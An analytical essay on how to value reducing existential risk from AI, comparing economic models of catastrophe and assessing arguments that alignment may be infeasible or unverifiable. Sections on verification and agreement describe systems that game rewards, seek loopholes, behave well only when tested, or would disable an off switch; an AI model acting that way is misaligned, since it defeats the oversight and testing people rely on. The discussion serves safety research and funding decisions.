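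p(doom) = *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄

Setting all four to 50% gives 19%. Growiec and Prettner do not claim to know the real values and ask what follows from different ones. If AI takes over and everything goes well, the economy grows by 5% to 40% a year, compared with 1.75% without a takeover.

How much risk the planner should accept in return depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. A parameter *θ* measures this. When *θ* is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, so welfare has no ceiling. When *θ* is above 1 there is a ceiling, and no amount of wealth can make up for much risk of extinction. With 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, the planner accepts up to a 45% chance of immediate extinction if *θ* is 1, but only 0.28% if *θ* is 1.5. (One passage of the paper misprints the second figure as 0.0028%.)

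Growiec and Prettner calculate how much a planner would pay to make AI safe if nobody could halt its development. They set *θ* at 1, which they regard as the cautious choice. To remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever. With a 1% chance of immediate extinction and a further 1% chance 50 years later, the planner would give up 25% of consumption in the case with 30% growth. The figure is at least 12% in every case they tried, which they summarise as "at least 10%".

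The planner would make such payments out of wealth that safe AI would create, so they would be less painful than they sound. In an economy that grows by 30% a year, people who give up 10% of their consumption reach any given standard of living about four months later than they otherwise would, and people who give up 87.5% reach it about seven years later.

The assumption that AI cannot be stopped is therefore important. If a planner with *θ* above 1 could stop it, they would refuse to build a system that carried more than a tiny risk, rather than pay almost everything to reduce the risk.

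The model also implicitly assigns a value to a year of life. Welfare depends on the ratio of consumption to the minimum needed to survive, and the published tables are consistent with a ratio of about 47,000. That is roughly annual American consumption per person in dollars, which implies a minimum of $1 a year. When *θ* is 1.5, this makes a year of life worth over 400 years of consumption, compared with about 4.5 in Jones's calculation. Using Jones's value instead raises the acceptable risk from 0.28% to about 20%.

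The payments are less sensitive, because their calculation uses a *θ* of 1. Using Jones's value lowers the 25% to about 19%, and the minimum across all cases from 12% to about 6%. So the finding that small risks justify large payments holds up much better than the finding that the planner should accept almost no risk.

Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world spends far too little on safety, and cite an estimate that about 400 people worked on alignment in 2022. But the payments in their model buy complete safety, and the model has no term for how much risk a given sum removes. Their results show that the benefit could justify far more spending if it reduces the risk.

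### Counting future generations

Discounting at 3% a year gives the distant future little weight, but many people who worry about extinction think that later lives matter as much as present ones. In *High Risk, Low Reward*, a blog post about his academic paper of the same name, Thorstad illustrates the difference with the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison of a war that kills 99% of all people and a war that kills everyone. The second war is about 1% worse if only the living count, but it may be vastly worse if future generations count too, because survivors of the first war could rebuild.

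In *Summary*, a short account of Thorstad's paper *High risk, low reward*, Harris explains that some people infer that making extinction even slightly less likely is by far the best use of limited resources. *High risk, low reward* argues that, under a range of assumptions, believing that the risk is high greatly reduces the value of lowering it, even though a higher risk seems to strengthen the case for doing so.

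The argument uses a simple model that Toby Ord devised. Each century that humanity survives is worth *v*, and every century carries the same extinction risk *r*. (Here *r* is a probability, not the relative reduction it stood for in the basic equation.) A project cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leaves the risk in later centuries unchanged.

1. If humanity survives this century it gains *v*. It then has a 1 − *r* chance of gaining *v* from the next century, a (1 − *r*)² chance of gaining it from the one after, and so on. These terms add up to *v*/*r*.
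2. Without the project, the chance of surviving this century is 1 − *r*. With it, the chance is 1 − (1 − *f*)*r*, an increase of *f* × *r*.
3. The value of the project is this increase times what survival is worth, *f* × *r* × *v*/*r*, which equals *f* × *v*.

The value of cutting this century's risk by a given fraction does not depend on how high the risk is. If the risk is 20% per century, a project that removes a tenth of this century's risk adds 2 percentage points to the chance of survival, and survival is worth five centuries on average, so the project is worth a tenth of a century. If the risk is 2% per century, the same relative cut adds only 0.2 points, but survival is worth 50 centuries on average, so the project is still worth a tenth of a century. Even removing all of this century's risk would be worth no more than one century of human life.

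In the basic equation, a higher probability of catastrophe makes a given relative reduction more valuable because the loss stays the same. In Ord's model, the loss shrinks as the risk grows, because a humanity that survives this century will probably die out in a later one. A project that removes a fixed number of percentage points is therefore worth less when the risk is higher. Removing half a point is worth a quarter of a century's value when the risk is 2%, but only a fortieth when it is 20%.

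A value of *f* × *v* can still be large. A century with 8 billion people contains 800 billion years of life, so a relative cut of 1% is worth 8 billion of those years. If that cut costs $1 billion a year for a century, as Lewis assumed, each year of life costs $12.50 whatever the level of risk, about an eighth of the cost at GiveWell's charities. The argument refutes the claim that reducing the risk is astronomically valuable, but not the claim that it is worth doing.

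The model also implies that pessimists have less reason to argue about whether to count future generations. Counting them makes the relative cut over 300 times as valuable as it is on Lewis's count of living people if the risk is 1% per century, but only about 16 times as valuable if the risk is 20%.

### If the danger is temporary

Everything in this argument depends on later centuries being as dangerous as this one. Many people who are worried about AI think instead that humanity is in a "time of perils", a short period of high risk that will end in lasting safety if people get through it. Aligned AI might be what ends it. (If alignment is infeasible the danger may last much longer, a case that a later section takes up.)

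If the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later century, survival is worth about 1,000 centuries, instead of five under a constant 20% risk. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is then worth 20 centuries, 200 times as much as before. The probability no longer cancels out, because the risk people can reduce now is separate from the risk that limits how long the future lasts.

The dangerous period has to be short for this to work. If the 20% risk continued for ten centuries before it fell, humanity would have only an 11% chance of reaching safety, and the same project would be worth less than three centuries. Thorstad doubts there is good evidence that the risk will fall quickly to a very low level.

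But a funder does not need to be sure that the risk will drop. With a 10% credence that it drops to 0.1% after this century and a 90% credence that it stays at 20%, the project has an expected value of about two centuries, nearly all of it from the less likely case. A sceptic has to put the credence of a drop well below 1% to bring the value back near *f* × *v*.

*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, makes a related argument. It quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who considers it overconfident to give either a very high or a very low probability to humanity's surviving for a billion years. It also suggests that a constant risk might be far below the 0.1% a year that some economists assume. Humanity's expected future is 1,000 years at a risk of 0.1% a year and 10,000 years at 0.01%. If the two rates are equally likely, the expected future is 5,500 years. A known risk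 of about 0.018% a year, much closer to the lower rate, would give the same result.

The second point helps only if the project removes a fixed amount of risk, or if today's risk is separate from the long-run risk. If the two risks are the same unknown constant, a relative cut is worth *f* × *v* whatever the constant is, and therefore also on average. A lower long-run risk then doesn't raise the project's value. Someone who thinks AI is an unusual danger of this century can reasonably assume that the two risks are separate.

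Muñoz Morán's report for Rethink Priorities, *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, compares 20 combinations of assumptions about risk and value for a project that lowers extinction risk by a relative 0.01%. The table shows the project's value, in years of the present world's value, if the effect lasts one year.

| Future risk | Constant value | Value grows with time | Value grows with the cube of time | Value soars, then levels off |
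|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.0001 | 0.0005 | 0.07 | 36 |
| High, then low | 0.0018 | 0.18 | 10,900 | 1,720 |
| Two dangerous periods | 0.0015 | 0.15 | 8,820 | 1,400 |
| Steadily declining | 0.0001 | 0.0006 | 0.11 | 41 |

The first entry is Thorstad's *f* × *v*, calculated per year instead of per century. Assuming the danger is temporary multiplies this value by only 18, because the risk falls from about 0.2% a year to 0.01% but not below. Assuming cubic growth, which modellers use for a civilisation that spreads through space, then multiplies the value by about 6 million. Adding a second dangerous period some centuries later reduces the value by less than a fifth.

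The project can also have a very large value if the risk never falls but the world soon becomes vastly better, perhaps because of AI. The last column shows this case, in which the project is worth 36 years.

Results also grow with persistence, which is how long a project keeps the risk down. An effect that lasts 50 years is worth about 50 times as much as one that lasts one year. Muñoz Morán doubts that many projects last more than 50 years, because politics and technology change and someone else would often have done the same thing later.

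The long-run risk of 0.01% a year is also a strong assumption, because it implies a chance of less than 1 in 10^43 that humanity survives another million years. Lowering it to 1 in a million a year would make a temporary danger about 100 times as important, even with constant value. The report's text also gives an upper limit of two billion years for the project's value, but no figure in its table of results exceeds 2.5 million. Muñoz Morán warns readers not to rely on specific numbers from the model because there is so little data to fit it to.

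### Where the probability matters most

Disagreements among forecasters affect these models very differently. The table shows how each model's output changes when the probability of catastrophe rises tenfold and everything else stays the same.

| Quantity | Effect of a tenfold higher probability | Assumption that matters at least as much |
|---|---|---|
| Best share of GDP to spend, from 1% to 10% risk, with all costs counted | Rises from zero to 15.8% | How much risk the first spending removes |
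| Years of life saved per dollar, living people only | Ten times higher | Cost of a given relative reduction |
| Share of consumption worth paying for safe AI, from two 1% risks to two 10% risks | Rises from 25% to 94% | Economic growth if AI goes well |
| Value of a relative cut, constant risk | No change | Value of a century |
| Value of removing a fixed number of points, constant risk | Ten times lower | Value of a century |
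| Value of a relative cut, temporary danger | Ten times higher | Later risk and growth in value |

The probability of catastrophe matters most when a model counts only living people, because the loss is then nearly fixed. People broadly agree on how many are alive and how long they can expect to live. Using a typical AI researcher's estimate of 10% instead of a tournament superforecaster's 0.38% makes a project worth 26 times as much, which can decide whether it beats global health charities.

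When the models include future generations, their results depend more on the value placed on avoiding the catastrophe than on its probability. The 26-fold dispute over the probability is small compared with the 6-million-fold difference in value between constant and cubic growth, and more surveys about AI would not settle which kind of growth to expect. At the higher values, almost any project with a positive expected effect beats global health, but a funder cannot use those values to choose among safety projects that protect the same future.

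## The evidence on whether alignment could be infeasible

The infeasible branch contributes just over half of the risk in the three-branch example, but its 15% probability is invented. A funder who wants a realistic figure needs evidence on whether any achievable amount of work would make highly capable AI reliably safe.

### Four meanings of "infeasible"

People who call alignment impossible may be making any of four claims:

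- **Logical impossibility:** no AI system can be both highly capable and reliably safe.
- **Unverifiability:** safe systems could exist, but nobody could guarantee or confirm that a particular system is one of them.
- **Lack of time:** researchers could solve the problem eventually, but somebody will build dangerous AI first.
- **Excessive cost:** a solution exists, but it makes AI so slow or expensive that developers who use it lose to competitors who don't.

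The claims differ in what a longer delay before highly capable AI would achieve.

| Claim | Would a longer delay remove the obstacle? |
|---|---|
| Logical impossibility | No |
| Unverifiability | Only as far as it comes from ignorance and not from a mathematical limit |
| Lack of time | Yes, if the delay is long enough and researchers use it |
| Excessive cost | Not by itself, but it gives researchers time to find cheaper methods and governments time to bind every developer to the same rules |

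Soares is pessimistic mostly because he expects somebody to deploy a dangerous system before researchers have had enough time to finish. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty*, which ranks possible worlds by how hard alignment is, describes its hardest levels as "probably impossible in practice, if not in principle". That wording could cover all four claims. The scale also treats alignment as a continuing effort to keep safety techniques ahead of what the newest systems require. If that is right, a single delay may not be enough, because researchers could run short of time again with each new generation of AI.

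### Limits on agreement

The most careful formal results come from *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026), a paper at AAAI, a major AI conference. The paper models alignment as a conversation among *N* agents, some human and some AI, about *M* objectives, such as honesty or privacy. The agents start with different beliefs, exchange messages and update their beliefs rationally. They count as aligned when, for every objective, the scores any two agents expect differ by at most *ε*, except with a small probability *δ*.

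Nayebi proves that in some cases any method of communication needs at least this many bits, up to a constant factor:

*M* × *N*² × log(1/*ε*)

The *N*² appears because every pair of agents has to agree, and the *M* appears because they have to agree on every objective. The result holds even for agents with unlimited computing power.

The bound is small for a short list of objectives. With 5 objectives, 10 agents and an allowed difference of 0.01, it is about 3,300 bits if the constant is 1, which is less than a short email. A million objectives would raise it to about 83 megabytes. The bound becomes prohibitive only when the number of objectives is astronomical, for instance if every possible state of the world needs its own objective, since a world described by 100 yes-or-no facts has about 10³⁰ states.

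Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is intractable and that people should settle on a short list. This conclusion depends on human values consisting of a very large number of separate objectives. They may not, since a single general rule such as "do not kill people" covers an enormous number of states.

The bound is also a worst case. Nayebi shows that some combinations of objectives and starting beliefs require this much communication, but the ones people actually have may require less.

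A stronger bound includes *D*, the number of states the world can be in, and *ν*, a measure of how far apart the agents' starting beliefs are:

*M* × *N*² × (*D* × *ν* + log(1/*ε*))

With a million states and *ν* at 0.1, the earlier example now needs about 50 million bits, or 6 megabytes. With 10³⁰ states, it needs far more than anyone could ever send. But this result also assumes that each bit can shift the agents' beliefs only by a limited factor, that their initial knowledge has a particular structure, and that they first reach shared starting beliefs by one specific procedure. Agents who communicate in another way might need far fewer bits.

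Nayebi also analyzes agents with limited computing power, which learn about each other's beliefs by sampling. They may need about 1/*ν* samples to find a difference of size *ν*, so a one-in-a-million difference could take a million samples. Nayebi concludes from this that reward hacking, in which a system scores well in a way its designers did not intend, is "globally inevitable" when there are very many possible situations. The practical advice is to focus testing on the situations where failure would be most dangerous. A failure too rare for tests to find will usually also be too rare to matter, unless something makes it more common in use, as an AI system that searches for loopholes could.

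Nayebi also gives algorithms that reach agreement, and calls alignment "tractable in principle". For agents with limited computing power, however, the guarantee is very weak. Two agents with a single objective and loose standards might need a number of steps that is about 19 trillion digits long. This is an upper limit on how long one method could take, and nobody has proved that the agents need anything close to it.

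Agreement is also not quite the same as safety, because an AI system could know exactly what people want and ignore it, or disagree with them about many things and still let them switch it off. Nayebi recommends getting around the bounds by aiming for something much narrower than all human values. A follow-up paper proposes corrigibility, which here includes letting people shut the system down. The paper gives the system five goals in strict order of priority: defer to humans, preserve the off switch, be truthful, keep side effects small, and do the task.

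Because the goals are strictly ranked, no amount of success at the task can justify disabling the off switch. With only five goals, the bound on the number of objectives hardly matters. But the proof applies to systems that already have these goals, at least approximately. It is an open question whether developers can cheaply train a highly capable system to have them.

### Limits on verification

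Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, asks how hard it is to check that a finished system is safe. The paper is a single-author preprint, and in June 2025 a computer-checked version of its proofs was still in progress. Its main theorem concerns systems flexible enough to follow any rule that depends on *m* yes-or-no inputs. The proof has three steps:

1. Take a logical formula with *m* variables, each either true or false.
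2. Build a system that reads values for the variables and acts unsafely exactly when they make the formula false.
3. The system is perfectly safe only if the formula is true for all 2^*m* combinations of values. Anyone with a method that always checks safety quickly could therefore also check quickly whether any formula is always true.

That last problem is coNP-complete. Nobody knows a method that solves every case quickly, and most experts doubt that one exists. With 100 variables, trying every combination at a billion a second would take about 40 trillion years.

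This argument is sound, but it is about the systems that would be hardest to check. Many formulas are easy to check, and developers can choose AI designs that are easier to check. They don't need a test that works on every possible AI system if they can build one system and confirm that it is safe.

Yao also claims that practical safety standards, such as one failure in a billion, fall within the range where checking is intractable. The proof doesn't support this. It covers only required error rates below 1 in 2^*m*, and one in a billion is below that only when *m* is 29 or less. There are then at most about 540 million inputs, and a computer can try them all. When there are more inputs, developers can test a random sample. If 3 billion random inputs produce no failures, developers can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below one in a billion.

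Random testing works only if the test inputs resemble those the system receives in use. Yao defends worst-case analysis by arguing that highly capable AI would break this condition. A system with the wrong goals would look for the rare situations in which its safeguards fail, and it might behave well whenever it detected a test. This is a good reason to distrust test results from a system that may be working against its users. But the argument assumes that the system already has the wrong goals, so it can't show that developers are unable to build one with the right goals.

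Several of Yao's other results are weaker. One is that safe systems are extremely rare among all possible systems. With five yes-or-no inputs there are about 4.3 billion possible rules, and Yao assumes that exactly one is safe. This rarity would matter if developers picked systems at random, but any programmer can write the rule that correctly reports whether a five-digit binary number is even, which is also one in 4.3 billion.

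Another claimed result is that robustly safe neural networks take up none of the space of possible networks, just as a line takes up no area. The proof relies on the claim that a tiny change can always make a safe network unsafe. This is false for a network whose safety margin is comfortably above the required level, because a small enough change leaves the margin above that level.

Yao also claims that for any list of alignment techniques, there is a system that none of them can make safe. One counterexample is a technique that replaces every system with one that always refuses to act, which would be safe but useless. A corrected theorem would have to require that the technique keeps the system useful, and Yao's proof does not use that condition.

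### Arguments about prediction and control

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give a less formal argument in an essay for Open Philanthropy's AI Worldviews Contest. They think prediction is a more basic problem than alignment, because knowing that a system is aligned requires knowing roughly what it will do.

One argument that alignment could be infeasible starts with a result that Alfonseca and colleagues published in 2021. It builds on the proof that no program can decide, for every other program, whether it will eventually stop, which is known as the halting problem. An AI system could be designed to run an arbitrary program and harm people only if that program stops. A method that could judge the safety of every AI system would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such method exists.

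Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this leaves plenty of room for safe AI. The same reasoning shows that no method can decide, for every possible program, whether it behaves like a calculator, and people still build reliable calculators. They think AI is harder because a highly intelligent system would probably be able to run any program. But a system can be able to run any program without making its treatment of people depend on the results.

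Their own argument is meant to apply to particular systems:

1. No intelligent system can predict the result of its own deliberation with certainty before it deliberates.
2. If a simple method could predict whether a very intelligent system would act safely, the system could run that method on itself and so predict the result of its deliberation.
3. Therefore no such method exists.

The argument's proponents admit that it does not rule out methods that give probabilities. People can often predict their own choices with fair confidence, for example that they won't have ice cream for dinner. The argument rules out at most proof of safety, and funders and regulators already accept risks in aviation and medicine without such proof.

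Even the claim about proof is doubtful. An AI system can rule out one action without predicting all its decisions. If a bank rejects every payment above $100, a system that uses the account can predict with certainty that it will not spend $200 at once, however long it takes to choose what to buy. The difficulty with highly capable AI is finding limits that it can't get around, which is an engineering problem as well as a logical one.

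Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that probabilistic methods will work. They cite the good regulator theorem, which holds that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it. A controller for a very intelligent system might then have to be as complex and dangerous as the system itself. But how detailed the model must be depends on what the controller has to control. For example, a thermostat can keep a room at 20 degrees without a model of the people in it.

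Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, argues that the burden of proof is on those who think the control problem can be solved. He wrote in 2021 that nobody had published a proof, or even a rigorous argument, that it can be solved in principle. He also pointed out that computer scientists usually check that a problem is not in an unsolvable class before they invest in solving it. His argument is a reasonable case for spending some money on the question, but it is weak evidence that alignment is impossible, since engineers have solved many problems, including powered flight, without first proving that a solution existed.

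A different argument, called substrate-needs convergence, concerns machines that can maintain and reproduce themselves without people. Some of their parts will happen to affect the world in ways that help those parts survive and spread, so those parts will become more common. Electronic hardware tolerates a much wider range of temperatures and pressures than human bodies do. According to this argument, the machines will, over a long enough time, change the planet in ways that suit their hardware until people can no longer live there, whatever goals the machines were given.

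The argument identifies a real pressure but does not show that nothing could resist it. Selection needs variation between copies, and computers can detect and correct copying errors very reliably. Safe AI systems could also watch for harmful changes and reverse them. Supporters reply that no controller can track all the physical effects of a global network of machines. To show that the outcome is inevitable, they would have to show that the effects a controller misses add up faster than it can correct the ones it finds. The argument also gives no reason to expect a catastrophe this century, and it does not apply if people keep control of the machines' production.

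### A good mind as an existence proof

The most direct reply to the claim that alignment is logically impossible is that some people are both intelligent and good. *If we had known the atmosphere would ignite* proposes a $10 million prize for a proof that alignment is impossible. One commenter doubted that such a proof could exist, arguing that someone could in principle simulate the most intelligent and moral people at 10,000 times normal speed. Each simulated person would do 27 years of thinking in a day.

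The proposer of the prize answered that someone trustworthy at 10,000 times normal speed might not be at 20,000 or 30,000, because greater power brings new temptations. Many historical cases support this worry. But it would show that alignment is logically impossible only if it held for every possible mind, and nobody has given a reason to think it does.

Another commenter asked what impossibility could mean here. If good outcomes are possible and a machine could work out which actions lead to them, it is hard to see why no machine could take those actions. The commenter also thought that proving safety can't be guaranteed would stop few developers, because someone 99.9% certain that a system was safe would probably launch it anyway.

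The existence proof makes logical impossibility unlikely, but it doesn't help much in judging the other three claims. Nobody knows how to simulate a person, and companies are building AI by other means. Even if a safe design exists, developers may not find it in time or may choose a cheaper one.

### Evidence from research so far

AI safety researchers have worked on alignment for about 25 years without solving it. How worrying this is depends on how much progress one would have expected. In the earlier example of a problem that would take between 1,000 and 1,000,000 researcher-years, 15,000 years of work had a 39% chance of success if the problem was soluble. Someone who began with a 15% credence that it was insoluble should raise that credence to about 22%. If the chance of success by now was 10%, the credence should rise to 16%.

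Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, also treats early failure as weak evidence that alignment is infeasible. In Rohin Shah's summary of an AI Impacts interview, Christiano argues that people usually solve clean algorithmic problems within ten years or prove them impossible. In his view, if the clean version of alignment proved impossible, that would suggest a messier problem, and such problems might take more concerted effort but tend to consist of many fairly easy tasks.

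Shah agrees with the rule but doubts that it applies to alignment, because nobody has stated the problem without relying on vague ideas such as "trying to do something". A messy problem may therefore take longer than ten years. The rule also has notable exceptions, such as P versus NP, a clean problem that has been open since 1971.

One rough way to judge the difficulty is to compare alignment with past projects by the amount of work they took. A 2026 attempt, based largely on language models' estimates, gives these figures:

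| Project | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Steam engine safety, about 1700 to 1900 | 15,000–30,000 |
| Rocketry, up to the end of the Apollo programme | 3.3–3.7 million |
| P versus NP, so far | 3,000–6,000 |
| AI safety and alignment, so far | 3,600–27,000 |

The same assessment includes a guess that alignment is 10% to 20% done, and rates it as probably harder than steam engine safety and easier than Apollo. If researchers have put in about 10,000 person-years, the total needed would be 50,000 to 100,000. That is a manageable amount of work, but with 1,100 people in the field and growth of 25% a year, as Hazem assumed, it would take another 10 to 14 years. Hazem expected AGI in about seven. On these numbers, alignment is feasible but would be finished about three to seven years after AGI arrives, so delaying AGI by a few years could give researchers enough time.

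The conclusion depends mostly on the estimate of how much work is done, which is little more than an impression. It also assumes that each person-year adds the same amount of progress. If alignment needs a new idea that few people are looking for, as P versus NP seems to, extra staff may hardly speed it up.

Researchers used to worry that people would have to write down human values in a form that a machine could follow. Language models have removed that obstacle, because they learn a detailed picture of those values from text, and developers can use one model to judge another's behaviour against them. But a system can learn what people value without adopting those values as its own goals, and researchers worry most about systems that don't adopt them.

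Success with current systems is also only weak evidence that alignment is feasible, as Anthropic cautions. Suppose someone has a 15% credence that alignment is infeasible, and thinks developers would have a 90% chance of fixing today's failures if it is feasible and a 70% chance if it is not. Seeing those failures fixed should lower the credence only to about 12%.

There is less evidence on whether safety measures would put competing developers at too great a disadvantage. Shah argued that racing is a bad choice for everyone involved, because moving a little faster brings a little more power and a little more risk of extinction. For example, if skipping a safety step raises a developer's chance of leading the industry by 5 percentage points and the risk of extinction by 2 points, skipping it makes sense only for a developer who values leadership more than 40% as highly as survival. If the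 developer believes the extra risk is only 0.1 points, the threshold falls to 2%. Shah said he would worry more if some developers did not believe in the danger, or if a small lead could bring lasting dominance.

### Stated probabilities

Published probabilities that alignment is infeasible are hard to find, and the closest ones are for narrower or different claims. Adam Gleave, another researcher AI Impacts interviewed, gave about a 10% chance that the problem is as hard as a caricature of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's position, in which any design not based on mathematical principles is unsafe. Even then, a design based on such principles could be safe. Shah reports that the institute itself considers alignment "probably impossible" for prosaic AGI, meaning highly capable AI built with roughly today's methods, which leaves open whether other methods would work.

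Christiano thought that AI risk reduces the expected value of the future by about 10%, and that a concerted effort could cut this loss to 5%. If infeasible alignment would still destroy 80% of that value on average after such an effort, his estimates imply that the probability of infeasibility is at most about 6%. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to give a probability of catastrophe, arguing that nobody can predict the behaviour of systems more intelligent than people, though they think their argument makes catastrophe more likely.

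With so few direct estimates, a modeller has to choose a figure mostly by judgement. A credence of a few percent or less seems reasonable for the claim that alignment is logically impossible, because no proof comes close to establishing it and the existence of good human minds is evidence against it. Unverifiability is likely if it means that nobody will ever prove a highly capable system safe, but a system can be safe without a proof. A figure as high as 15% for the infeasible branch is easier to defend if the branch includes worlds where researchers run out of time or competitors refuse to pay for safety. In those worlds, a delay or a binding agreement between developers could still prevent catastrophe.

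## How a model should treat the case in which alignment is infeasible

The three-branch example has a total risk of 23.5%, made up of 1.0 percentage points from the easy branch, 10.5 from the effort-dependent branch and 12.0 from the infeasible branch. Suppose a funder is considering an alignment research programme that would remove 10% of the risk wherever such research can help. It can help only in the effort-dependent branch, because developers in the easy branch already have methods that are good enough, and no amount of research makes AI safe in the infeasible branch. The programme therefore removes 10% of the 10.5 points, or 1.05 points. Applying the 10% to the whole 23.5% would wrongly give a reduction of 2.35 points.

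If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people, a funder who used the total risk would expect to save 188 million lives instead of the correct 84 million.

The error grows as the funder becomes more pessimistic about alignment. If the infeasible branch has a probability of 30% instead of 15%, and the other two shrink in proportion, the total risk rises to 33.5% and the careless calculation gives 3.35 points. The true benefit falls to 0.86 points because the effort-dependent branch is less likely. A higher probability of catastrophe can therefore be a reason to expect less from alignment research.

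### Actions that work in the infeasible branch

The 80% risk in the infeasible branch depends on somebody building highly capable AI. Laws, treaties, limits on computing power and agreements between developers could all make that less likely. If these measures cut the chance that anyone builds it by a relative 5%, the risk within the branch falls from 80% to 76%, and the total risk falls by 0.6 percentage points.

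Another option is to look for a proof that alignment is infeasible. Suppose a research project has a 10% chance of finding one if alignment really is infeasible, and developers have a 30% chance of stopping permanently once they see it. The project then removes 3% of the 12.0 points, or 0.36 points.

Restraint also lowers the risk in the other branches, because a system that nobody builds cannot cause a catastrophe. The table completes the example and gives all reductions in percentage points.

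| Action | Easy | Effort-dependent | Infeasible | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% reduction applied to everything (mistaken) | 0.10 | 1.05 | 1.20 | 2.35 |
| Alignment research | 0 | 1.05 | 0 | 1.05 |
| 5% lower chance that anyone builds the system | 0.05 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 1.18 |
| Search for a proof of infeasibility | 0 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

Restraint looks slightly better than research here, but the table leaves out the benefits lost when AI is not built. In the easy and effort-dependent branches, the AI that people give up would usually have been safe. Good outcomes in those two branches have a combined probability of 73.5%. If all of them involve highly capable AI, reducing the chance of building it by 5% gives up 3.7 percentage points of good outcomes to avoid 1.18 points of catastrophe. The trade is worthwhile only if losing the benefits of AI forever is less than about a third as bad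 as an existential catastrophe.

A temporary delay does much less harm. About 60 million people die each year. If safe AI would prevent half of those deaths, a one-year delay would lose 30 million lives in the 73.5% of cases where AI would have gone well, or 22 million in expectation. Adding about 0.28 percentage points of extinction risk for 8 billion people would cause the same expected loss. A funder who gives full weight to a very long future would treat the harm from a year's delay as negligible.

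Restraint has to last in the infeasible branch, because researchers can't use the extra time to finish their work as they can in the effort-dependent branch. If there is a 1% chance each year that somebody breaks the ban and builds the system, the ban has a 48% chance of surviving from 2026 to 2100. Counting only bans that survive would roughly halve the 0.6 points from restraint and the 0.36 points from a proof.

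Even those figures are too favorable to a ban, because the example covers only catastrophes this century. A ban that fails in 2101 counts as a complete success, although people born later would face the same danger. The same ban has a 13% chance of lasting 200 years. A ban that eventually fails still helps people alive today. If they have about 40 years left on average, postponing extinction by ten years saves roughly a quarter of their remaining lives.

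### The cost of a mistaken proof

According to a commenter on *What would we do if alignment were futile?*, Roman Yampolskiy has said that a proof that alignment is impossible would be highly valuable. The commenter expected such a proof to push people to invest in banning dangerous AI and in surviving a world where others build it anyway, but a proof can convince people even if it is wrong.

Suppose the search also has a 1% chance of producing a convincing but mistaken proof if alignment is feasible. The feasible branches have a combined probability of 85%, so the overall chance of a mistaken proof is 0.85%, compared with 1.5% for a valid one. More than a third of convincing proofs would be wrong. If that 1% were 5%, about three quarters would be wrong.

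If developers believe a mistaken proof, they avoid some risk but lose the benefits of safe AI. Suppose they again stop for good 30% of the time, and losing those benefits is half as bad as an existential catastrophe. With a 1% chance of error, mistaken proofs cause a net loss of about 0.08 points, which reduces the 0.36-point gain from valid proofs to 0.28. With a 5% chance, the loss is 0.38 points, slightly more than the gain.

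These figures assume that nobody ever finds the mistake. If somebody finds it and the stop ends, the loss is much smaller, so a funder of such research should also pay for independent checking. Software can check the logic of a proof but can't show that its assumptions fit real AI systems, and the assumptions of Yao's theorem don't fit them well enough. A mistaken proof could also do harm without stopping any developer, if it persuaded people to abandon alignment research that would have worked.

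*What would we do if alignment were futile?* calls for evidence that is easy for capable outsiders to check. The post predates ChatGPT, and its author no longer endorses it, but this advice still applies. Most of the actions it considers are costly or destructive, and it warns that false alarms do a lot of harm. One commenter was less sure how valuable it would be to show that the pessimists were wrong. A reply argued that this matters too, partly because people who overestimate a problem's difficulty may miss creative solutions.

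In its pessimistic scenario, where alignment is essentially unsolvable, Anthropic says its role is to gather as much evidence as possible that safety techniques cannot prevent catastrophe, and to warn institutions so that they can prevent the development of dangerous AI. Anthropic would treat the failure of its techniques as a key sign, though not proof, that the problem is insoluble, and would use better methods of measuring safety to convince others. In a "near-pessimistic" scenario, the effort might instead go into safety research while AI progress halts.

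How much such an alarm should raise the credence that alignment is infeasible depends on how often it sounds by mistake. Suppose tests have a 60% chance of raising the alarm if alignment is infeasible and a 10% chance if it is feasible. An alarm would raise a 15% credence in infeasibility to 51%. If infeasible cases look safe until very late, and the tests catch only 20% of them, an alarm would raise it to 26%. Anthropic expects that the signs may be sudden and hard to spot, and concludes that people should act as though they may be in such a scenario until they have enough evidence that they are not. A company that sells AI also has a reason to wait for stronger evidence, which is an argument for letting outsiders run the tests and publish the results.

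### What years without success imply

Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic model, in which difficulty lies between a lowest value *x* and a highest value *y*, can include infeasibility as an infinite difficulty with its own probability *q*. If researchers have put in *z* researcher-years without success, the credence in infeasibility becomes:

*q* / (*q* + (1 − *q*) × *s*), where *s* = ln(*y*/*z*) / ln(*y*/*x*)

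Here *s* is the chance that a solvable problem would still be unsolved. In the earlier example, with a range of 1,000 to 1,000,000 researcher-years, *s* is 61% after 15,000 researcher-years, so a prior credence of 15% in infeasibility rises to about 22%. The table continues the calculation.

| Researcher-years without success | Credence that alignment is infeasible | Chance that the next doubling succeeds | Same chance if alignment is certainly feasible |
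|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 15% | 9% | 10% |
| 15,000 | 22% | 13% | 17% |
| 60,000 | 30% | 17% | 25% |
| 250,000 | 47% | 27% | 50% |
| 500,000 | 64% | 36% | 100% |

Each further doubling of total work has a better chance of success than the last, even though infeasibility also becomes more likely. However, each doubling takes twice as much work as the one before. At 15,000 researcher-years, one more researcher-year has a 1 in 81,000 chance of solving the problem, compared with 1 in 63,000 if alignment is certainly feasible. At 60,000, the chance falls from 1 in 81,000 to 1 in 242,000.

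Failed research raises the credence that alignment is infeasible, by an amount that depends on how much work the hardest soluble case is assumed to need. If alignment could take up to 100 million researcher-years, 15,000 researcher-years without a solution raise the credence only from 15% to 19%, because a soluble problem would probably still be unsolved.

A modeller also has to know whether the 15% is a credence from before the research began. Someone who chose the figure this year, knowing the field's record, has already allowed for the failure and should not raise the figure again because of it.

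### When to move effort towards restraint

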